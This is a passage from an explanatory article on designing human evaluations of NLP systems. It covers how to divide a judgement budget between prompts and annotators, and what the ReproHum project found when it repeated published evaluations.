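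*Revisiting the Gold Standard* covers only summaries, but *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for preference judgements. Many comparisons with a large number of judgements would still need far more to separate the systems reliably. The paper also argues that a result is not reliable evidence for or against an improvement unless the researchers show that their study could have detected one. This seems too strict, because a confidence interval with the correct standard error shows how much a study has established, even if nobody planned the size of the study.

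### Four ways to spend 300 judgements

Most teams have a fixed budget, so they have to decide how to divide the judgements they can afford. If each annotator reads both systems' texts for a prompt and everyone does the same amount of work, the standard error of the average lead is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{SP}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{SA}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_E}{NK}\right)}$$

This is the earlier formula with *NK*, the number of judgements per system, in the last term, so it also covers designs in which each person reads only some of the prompts. More prompts shrink the first term, more annotators shrink the second, and more judgements in total shrink the third. If the total is fixed at 300, raising *K* leaves the third term unchanged and makes the first larger, because the study covers fewer prompts.

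The table compares four designs for the running example. The power figures are for a true lead of 0.2 and a test with the correct standard error. The last column shows how often the ordinary paired test, which uses one score per text and one difference per prompt, would give a significant difference between two equally good systems.

| Prompts | Judgements per text | Annotators | Standard error | Power | False positives |
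|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.171 | 21% | 27% |
| 100 | 3 | 60 | 0.102 | 50% | 6% |
| 300 | 1 | 60 | 0.088 | 63% | 6% |
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 0.163 | 23% | 32% |

Replacing three annotators with 60 makes by far the biggest difference. Also spreading the judgements over 300 prompts adds a smaller gain, about the same as collecting a third more judgements in the triple design. With only three annotators, the extra prompts hardly help and make the ordinary test slightly more misleading.

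Each annotator reads ten stories in both 60-annotator designs, so the work is the same. The single-judgement version is easier to analyse because no two annotators share a prompt, which makes a t-test on the 60 annotators' average leads valid.

Steen and Markert tested this choice by drawing small studies from their own ratings, some with one judgement per summary and some with three, but with the same total number of judgements. System scores from single judgements were always at least as close to the scores from the whole experiment as those from three judgements, and usually closer. This comparison slightly favours single judgements, because those samples include more of the 100 articles in the whole experiment. In the simulated studies, which don't have this problem, single judgements also always had more power, especially when the total was small. Judd, Westfall and Kenny had already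 derived the same result for psychology experiments.

The team in the running example would need about 450 prompts with one judgement per text, or about 200 with three, to detect a lead of 0.2 with 80% power. This assumes that each annotator reads five prompts. Collecting three judgements per text requires fewer prompts but about a third more judgements, 610 per system instead of 450. With fewer than 12 annotators, the team could not reach 80% power however many prompts it used. Detecting a lead of 0.1 would take about four times as many prompts and annotators.

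Sixty annotators are not always practical, since each one has to be recruited and taught the task. Suppose that this costs as much as having one person judge *t* prompts. With one judgement per text, the cheapest way to reach a given standard error is for each annotator to judge

$$m=\sqrt{t\times\frac{\sigma^2_{SP}+\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_{SA}}}$$

prompts. If *t* is 10, this comes to about 18 prompts per person in the running example, and to 11 and 21 with Card and colleagues' high and low variances. For 300 prompts, 18 per person means about 17 annotators and a standard error of 0.10. That is already much closer to the result with 60 annotators than to the result with three.

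### The evidence from translation

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) examined the same choices with a much larger set of ratings. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 English documents by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese. For each document, three translators from a pool of seven for German or six for Chinese judged every translation. They produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments, mostly single sentences.

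The researchers simulated studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and measured how consistently each design ranked the systems. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of stable pairs among all ordered pairs of studies with the same design. A pair is stable if every difference that was significant in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. For example, if A is significantly better than B and C is significantly better than D in the first study, A must also be ahead of B, and C ahead of D, in the second.

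One rating per translation was consistently more stable than two ratings on half as many documents. Uninformative designs can score well on this measure of stability, because a study that finds no significant differences can't be contradicted. The design with fewer documents was probably the less informative one and still scored lower, which makes the result stronger. Riley and colleagues also tried about a dozen other measures, including ordinary correlations, and all led to the same recommendations.

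Giving all the translations of a document to the same annotator also helped. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each annotator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, usually produced a result in between. That arrangement cancels an annotator's general leniency but not their reaction to a particular document.

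Agreement on single documents was a poor guide to overall agreement on the systems. Riley and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how similarly two translators ranked the systems. For German, tau averaged 0.40 on single documents and 0.69 over all the documents that both translators had judged. For Chinese, it was lower than for German on single documents, at 0.29, but higher over all shared documents, at 0.85.

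All the simulated studies for a language drew on the same six or seven translators, so a stable ranking does not prove that other translators would produce it. The raters were also experts who do this work regularly. Crowd workers may be noisier, which would increase the residual in the variance formula. When the total number of judgements is fixed, a larger residual makes the number of prompts matter less, but it is not a reason to prefer repeated judgements.

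### Studies that favour many judgements per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can be better than collecting fewer responses to more items.

Their simulations compare two models with a pool of human raters. The humans and both models each give *K* responses to every item, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is. Model A's responses come from the same distribution as the humans' responses. Model B's are shifted by a random amount, upwards for some items and downwards for others. In the main analysis, the better model has the average response closer to the human average, item by item. The researchers fitted the distributions to seven real datasets, six about offensive or abusive language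 and one of product reviews.

With a moderate shift, 100 responses per item gave the lowest p-values in six of the seven datasets. For the toxicity data, the smallest budget that gave a significant result was 2,000 responses, or 100 for each of 20 comments. In Homan and colleagues' table for this shift, 100 responses per item was also best in six of the seven datasets for a measure that counts the items on which each model is closer to the humans, although they describe this measure as an exception for which more items help more.

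In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", with totals from 100 to 50,000 responses and up to 500 per item. They found that the best split depends on the measure used to compare the models with the humans. The next table covers two of their four measures: whether a model's most common label matches the humans', and how far the whole distribution of labels differs. Each cell gives the smallest total number of responses that produced a significant result, followed by the best number of responses per item at that total.

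| Dataset | Most common label | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 (1 per item) | 250 (40 per item) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 (100 per item) | 250 (240 per item) |

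For matching the most common label, one or two responses per item were best in four of the five datasets. The fifth had 12 possible labels, so one or two responses would often miss the most common one. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items help when the goal is to match the majority, and more raters help when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. Their finding that three to five raters are often not enough applies mainly to the second goal.

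Some of the best-performing designs contain very few items. At 120 responses per item, 1,000 responses cover about eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 responses cover a single tweet. These designs work in the simulation because Pandita and colleagues made model B worse in a similar way on every item. A real system's faults may be concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, and a study with eight prompts could easily miss them. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one model of how systems go wrong and did not check their results by collecting new data.

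### Why the two groups do not conflict

In Homan and colleagues' simulation, the shifts in model B's responses average zero, so comparing only the overall averages of A and B should show essentially no difference, however many responses a team collects. The models differ in their distance from the human average on each item, and random noise increases that distance instead of cancelling out.

A simplified version shows how this reverses the advice. Suppose that responses to an item have a standard deviation of σ, that A's true average matches the humans', and that B's is wrong by δ, too high on half the items and too low on the rest. With *K* responses from the humans and from each model, the squared distance from the human average will on average be 2σ²/*K* for A and 2σ²/*K* + δ² for B. The difference to detect is therefore δ², and for normally distributed responses its standard error over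 *N* items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{12\sigma^4}{K^2}+\frac{8\delta^2\sigma^2}{K}\right)}$$

The first term has *K*² in the denominator, so doubling *K* reduces it more than halving *N* increases it. The second term depends only on the product *NK*, so the split does not affect it.

The next table applies both formulas to a total of 300. The middle column is for B's lead of 0.2 in the running example, with 60 annotators. The last column is for a model that is half a point off on every item, with σ = 1. Each figure is the true difference divided by its standard error, so higher is better, and about 2.8 gives 80% power. The figures for the smallest numbers of items are rough.

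| Items × judgements per item | Difference in average quality | Difference in distance from human responses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 × 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 30 × 10 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 × 30 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The same change has opposite effects on the two comparisons. Steen and Markert, like Riley and colleagues, studied which system's texts are better on average. Homan and colleagues, like *Forest vs Tree*, studied which model responds more like a group of people. The two pairs of studies can both be right, but a team that wants to know whether B writes better stories than A should follow the first pair.

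Homan and colleagues suggest applying their method to generated text by dropping the human reference responses and comparing the ratings that people give to each model's output. If the comparison uses average ratings, however, it is the same as the running example, and one judgement per text is again the better choice.

### Keeping track of who gave each response

Both simulation studies treat every response as coming from a new person, so they leave out the lasting preferences that cause trouble in small panels. In 2026, Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings and kept track of the annotators. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated every comment in a batch of 20. When the researchers resampled whole batches together with their raters, the total needed for a significant result on the most common label rose from 500 to 2,500. For several other measures, it rose from 500 to 1,000.

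The fivefold figure is approximate because the researchers tested only a few totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The first requirement could be anywhere between 250 and 500 and the second between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to nearly tenfold. But the direction agrees with Steen and Markert's simulations.

Tracking annotators made repeated judgements a better choice for some measures but not others. On the toxicity data, one response per comment remained the best choice for the most common label and for three related measures. For the average distance between label distributions, the best number of responses rose from nine to 20. But this dataset has only five raters per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same five people and can't show what 15 new raters would add. The chatbot safety data are better evidence because 123 people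 rated every conversation, and there the best number for the same measure rose from 40 to 100.

### When three judgements per text are still right

Triple annotation makes sense when the team needs a dependable score for each text, for example to choose the best stories for publication. It is also useful for checking an automatic judge, for example with the replacement test by Omar and colleagues, which requires more than one judgement per text.

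Another good reason is a shortage of prompts. Suppose that one more prompt, including the two stories written for it, costs *c* times as much as having one annotator judge both stories. For a fixed number of annotators, the best number of judgements per text is about

$$K=\sqrt{c\times\frac{\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_{SP}}}$$

which is twice the square root of *c* in the running example. In whole numbers, one judgement is best if *c* is below 0.5, and three are best if it is between 1.5 and 3. Prompts for stories cost almost nothing, so *c* is usually close to zero. It could easily exceed 1.5 if a doctor has to anonymise and check a medical record for every prompt. If the team has only 100 prompts and can't get more, further judgements of the same texts are the only kind it can buy. Going from one judgement to three, with each annotator still reading five prompts, would reduce the standard error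 from 0.15 to 0.10.

A team that also wants to measure agreement needs several judgements for only some of its texts. With 60 annotators and 300 judgements per system, the team could collect three judgements per text for 20 prompts and one per text for another 240. The standard error would be about 0.092 instead of 0.088. The 40 stories with three ratings would not give a precise alpha, but they would be enough to show whether annotators had badly misunderstood a criterion. A pilot study with the same overlap would show this before the team had spent most of its budget.

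Some tasks have only three qualified annotators, such as specialists in a rare disease or speakers of a small language. In that case, judging 100 prompts three times gives a standard error of 0.171, only slightly higher than the 0.163 from judging 300 prompts once. Triple annotation also lets the team compare B's lead in each person's judgments on the same texts, so differences can't come from one person having had prompts that were easier for B.

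## What happens when an evaluation is run again

A simulation can only rearrange the variation already in its ratings. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), an evaluation of machine translation, measures stability by drawing random subsets of 10% to 90% of its own ratings and comparing each subset's ranking of the systems with the ranking from all the data. Each subset is part of the full data and comes from the same annotators, so the two rankings are bound to be similar. Steen and Markert used a harder test, with random halves that shared no annotators, but all the annotators still had the same instructions and interface.

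A real repeat requires new ratings from new people. Karpinska and her colleagues got different results from new workers on different days, while Wong and Paritosh's two new panels closely matched each other on word similarity. ReproHum, a British-funded project with more than 20 partner laboratories, has systematically repeated published evaluations in language research in this way.

### Finding evaluations to repeat

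*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's difficulty in finding experiments that could be repeated. The team found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. They removed papers that had no new evaluation of system outputs, would cost over $2,000 to repeat, or needed specialists such as doctors. Of the 116 that remained, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for another team to repeat the work.

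The team then wrote to each paper's authors. For 71 of the 116 papers, no one replied. Authors replied about the other 45, but many could not help, most often because they had left a student post and had not kept the files. The team eventually obtained every detail on its list for 15 papers (13%).

One study chose six experiments and found flaws in five of them. Some had published wrong averages, or had a coding error that left the texts in a fixed order instead of shuffling them. One team had barred annotators who failed an attention check but kept the work they had already done. Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* that every experiment they had selected had flaws. One kind of flaw, loading the wrong system's outputs, makes a comparison meaningless.

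Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, checked the 5% figure on a new random sample of 20 papers. Only one paper, again 5%, supplied both the texts and the interface, though with a sample of 20 the true share could be as high as 25%. A lost file is not evidence that a paper's conclusion was wrong, but without it nobody can check the conclusion by repeating the study.

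### What a repeat holds fixed

In a ReproHum repeat, a laboratory reruns the judgements for one criterion on one dataset. It shows the same texts to new annotators, usually about as many as before and with similar backgrounds, and asks the same question. None of the annotators may be an author. The laboratory records its design on a standard datasheet beforehand and doesn't discuss the work with the original authors or with other laboratories. The project first tried to recover every detail of the original design, but found this impossible. It now chooses one solution for each missing detail, and both laboratories use it.

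A repeat uses the same texts, so it can show whether the result depends on the annotators but not whether it depends on the prompts. In the running example, suppose three new people read the same 200 stories. The old and new panels would put the same system ahead only about 80% of the time if B's true lead is 0.2, and about 54% of the time if the two systems are equally good. A single repeat is therefore weak evidence for or against the original study.

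### Scoring how close two studies are

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, proposes measures for four kinds of result. For a single number, such as a system's mean rating, the measure is a coefficient of variation with a correction for small samples. *RecourseBench* (2026), which applies it to machine-learning experiments, gives the formula, here as a percentage:

$$CV^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}$$

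Here *n* is the number of studies, *m* is the mean of their scores and *s*\* is an unbiased estimate of the standard deviation. For two studies, CV\* is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean. Before calculating CV\*, researchers shift the scale to start at zero, so a 1–4 scale becomes 0–3.

In *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, an overview of one round of repeats, Belz and Thomson (2024) call CV\* values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. They base these bands on the values from earlier repeats. A low mean inflates CV\*. For example, when two authors found no repetitions in one system's texts and two new annotators found 13, CV\* was 199, the highest possible value for two studies.

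System scores from the original and repeat evaluations are compared by correlation, which is not very informative with only two or three systems. Labels on individual texts are compared with Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, and findings by the share of system pairs that both evaluations put in the same order. Belz and Thomson consider this share the most important measure in many contexts. However, it counts a near tie as much as a large difference and doesn't account for statistical significance. Counting only the pairs that differed significantly in the original, as Riley and colleagues do, would be fairer.

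### The fluency of scientific definitions

In *Generating Scientific Definitions with Controllable Complexity* (August, Reinecke and Smith, 2022), three systems each defined 50 scientific terms twice, once simply and once technically, producing 300 definitions. One system, the SVM reranker, generates 100 candidates and uses a classifier to choose among them. The other two, GeDi and DExperts, use additional language models to steer the wording. Two annotators, one of them an author, rated the fluency of every definition from 1 to 4.

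Two laboratories repeated the evaluation in 2024, each with two new annotators. The table gives the mean ratings, each system's lead over the next, and alpha, which is approximate for Tilburg.

| | Original | Tilburg | Groningen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 1.81 |
| Lead of SVM reranker over GeDi | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
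| Lead of GeDi over DExperts | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Alpha | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The order of the systems held in both repeats, although every score was lower and the annotators agreed less. In the Groningen study, *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) also found the SVM reranker significantly more fluent than each of the other two systems. They could not confirm the original claim that its definitions were close to "very" fluent, because its average score fell from 3.71 to 3.02. Lower scores with the same ranking are what one would expect if the new annotators were stricter.

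Strictness doesn't explain the Tilburg results, though, because the SVM reranker and GeDi each lost about 0.6 of a point while DExperts lost only 0.05. GeDi's lead over DExperts shrank to a third of its original size. These annotators evidently minded DExperts' faults less than the original annotators did. The ranking stayed the same because the systems' scores were far apart. A change that large in the gap between two systems would easily reverse B's lead of 0.2 in the running example.

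Comparing leads is safer than comparing significance, as the test statistics show. For the SVM reranker against GeDi, *t* fell from 5.99 to 4.42 in Groningen, although the lead grew and the standardized difference barely changed (from 0.60 to 0.62). The original value fits a test on 200 separate ratings per system, and the new one fits a test on 100 averages. The original test therefore seems to have treated two ratings of the same definition as independent evidence.

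Li and colleagues suspect that the annotators understood fluency differently. The original annotators had received training, but nobody had recorded what it was, and the instructions for the fluency task were missing too. One Groningen annotator found the concept very ambiguous and counted factual errors against fluency. The original team had a separate question about accuracy, so its annotators had less reason to do this.

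### The accuracy of the same definitions

The results for that question about accuracy were very different. In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) asked two doctoral students in psychology, who could search the internet, whether each of the same 300 definitions contained a factual error. The table shows the percentage of definitions that both annotators flagged. The last column shows the results of a later check by language models.

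| System | Original | Bucharest | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% | 25% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 35% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 85% |

In the original study, the SVM reranker made by far the fewest errors. In the repeat, the three systems were nearly level and the SVM reranker was slightly the worst. For all three systems, 78% of definitions were flagged by at least one annotator. The original gap of 51 percentage points, over 100 definitions per system, is far too large to come from a few careless labels. The two pairs of annotators must have applied different standards or had different knowledge. The new annotators reported difficulty with incomplete definitions and slight inaccuracies, so they may have flagged vague definitions that the original pair accepted.

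Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, ran the language-model check because comparing two human studies can't show which is right. They gave the models the annotators' instructions and used as many models as there had been annotators per text. The models ranked the systems in the same order as the original study, and Belz and colleagues conclude that the original is probably closer to the truth. This agreement is better evidence when the task is to find factual errors than it would be if the task were to judge taste, though the models and the original annotators could have missed the same errors.

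Florescu and colleagues also recruited specialists for part of the set. Two medical students both flagged 59% of 174 medical definitions, and two physics experts both flagged 93% of 42 physics definitions. That makes about 141 errors, more than the 116 that both original annotators flagged in all 300 definitions. The original annotators probably missed many errors, even if they ranked the systems correctly.

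### When two laboratories disagree

Seven experiments in the 2024 and 2025 rounds had two completed repeats. The table shows how many pairs of systems kept their original order in each.

| Judgement | Annotators per repeat | One laboratory | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of paraphrases (2021 study) | 120 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning of paraphrases (2022 study) | 180 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
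| Fluency of definitions | 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Fluency of continuations | 96 and 90 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality of document summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The paraphrase studies are the clearest successes. In the 2021 study, two middling systems were only six points apart on a scale from −100 to 100, yet both laboratories ranked them in the same order. Each repeat had 120 annotators, so no one person's preference could affect the result much.

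In the fact-checking experiment, three people ranked explanations of 40 claims, one written by humans and two by systems. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, confirmed that the human explanation covered the most and that the two systems followed in the original order. At Peking University, three other annotators ranked the human explanation last. Annotators of the meeting summaries also disagreed about the human reference, giving it 4.60 out of 5 at one laboratory and 2.40 at the other. Much of the disagreement in both experiments was about the reference. All three panels ranked the two fact-checking systems in the same order, which is the result a developer would care about. But neither laboratory could recalculate the published fact-checking scores from the original responses, so those scores are themselves in doubt.

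The reversal for document summaries means very little because one laboratory gave the two systems average ranks of 1.49 and 1.46, so close that either system could have ranked first.

The experiment on continuations looks like a failure mainly because the overview counts the most common answer as the finding. Annotators chose the more fluent of two texts or called it a tie. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), could not reproduce the original results and noticed that their participants were more willing to choose a side. When DExperts was compared with the language model GPT-2, the original annotators preferred each 30% of the time and called the rest ties. In the repeat, 39% of answers favoured DExperts and 38% favoured GPT-2, so the finding changed from a tie to a win for DExperts, although its lead had grown by only one percentage point. Further tests, including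 one with an altered definition of fluency, led Dinkar and colleagues to conclude that the original study had collected too few ratings for meaningful comparisons and that the task was probably ambiguous.

A larger change occurred in an experiment with six systems that rewrite sentences in another style. Only one laboratory has repeated it so far. Six people rated how well each rewriting preserved the meaning, from 0 to 100. The system that originally scored highest, at 90, scored lowest in the repeat, at 46, and only six of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order. Five of the six original scores lay between 85 and 90, so some change in order was likely, but that can't explain why the top system's score fell by 44 points.

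Over both rounds, the partner laboratories completed 22 repeats of 15 experiments. Eleven repeats preserved the whole ranking, and 116 of 154 pairs of systems (75%) kept their order. In the pre-ReproHum repeats that Belz and colleagues collected in *Non-Repeatable Experiments*, the ranking was identical in only three of 13 comparisons. The later experiments differ from these in task and number of systems, so the improvement may not come from better methods.

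In repeats with at least 40 annotators, 48 of 56 pairs (86%) kept their order, compared with 68 of 98 (69%) in repeats with seven or fewer. The variance formula predicts that pairs will keep their order more often with larger groups, but the pairs within an experiment are not independent, and the larger groups also judged different tasks.

The 2025 overview also finds lower CV\* values when there are more annotators and when annotators compare texts instead of rating each one (an average of 16 for comparisons and 23 for ratings). The difference between comparisons and ratings is partly due to how CV\* is calculated, because a stricter panel lowers every system's mean rating, which raises CV\*, but can't lower every system's rank.

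### Does low agreement predict a failed repeat?

Only two of the experiments described here have an alpha for both the original and the repeats. The two originals used the same definitions and the same number of annotators, and their agreement was almost the same, at 0.63 for fluency and 0.59 for accuracy. The fluency ranking held in both repeats, but the accuracy ranking did not hold. Agreement in the repeats doesn't explain the difference either, since alpha was 0.45 in the successful Groningen study and 0.47 in the Bucharest study.

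Two experiments can't settle the question, and neither originally had low agreement by the standards of this field. Repeating an experiment with an original alpha of 0.2 would be more informative. The day-to-day changes that Karpinska and her colleagues found are a reason for caution when agreement is that low, though differences in leniency could have caused them.

Even with more cases, several things could hide a connection between agreement and whether a ranking repeats, or create a false one. New annotators may come from a different pool or work from reconstructed instructions. With two to four annotators, a ranking may change by chance. The gap between systems also matters, since systems that are far apart will keep their order despite poor agreement and near ties may switch even when agreement is good. The sample is selective too, because the project could repeat only experiments whose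 authors had answered and kept their files. If those authors were more careful than average, the 75% is too favourable.

Belz and colleagues write in *Non-Repeatable Experiments* that agreement "falls far short" of showing that a repeat would give similar results. Belz and Thomson suggest that a trial repeat may test an evaluation's quality better than agreement does. Under the variance model, agreement is also a weak predictor of a repeat's result, because a preference for one system barely affects alpha. A better predictor would be the original lead divided by a standard error that allows for differences between annotators. To compare this predictor with alpha, researchers would need the individual ratings from dozens of original studies, and ReproHum often could not obtain them.
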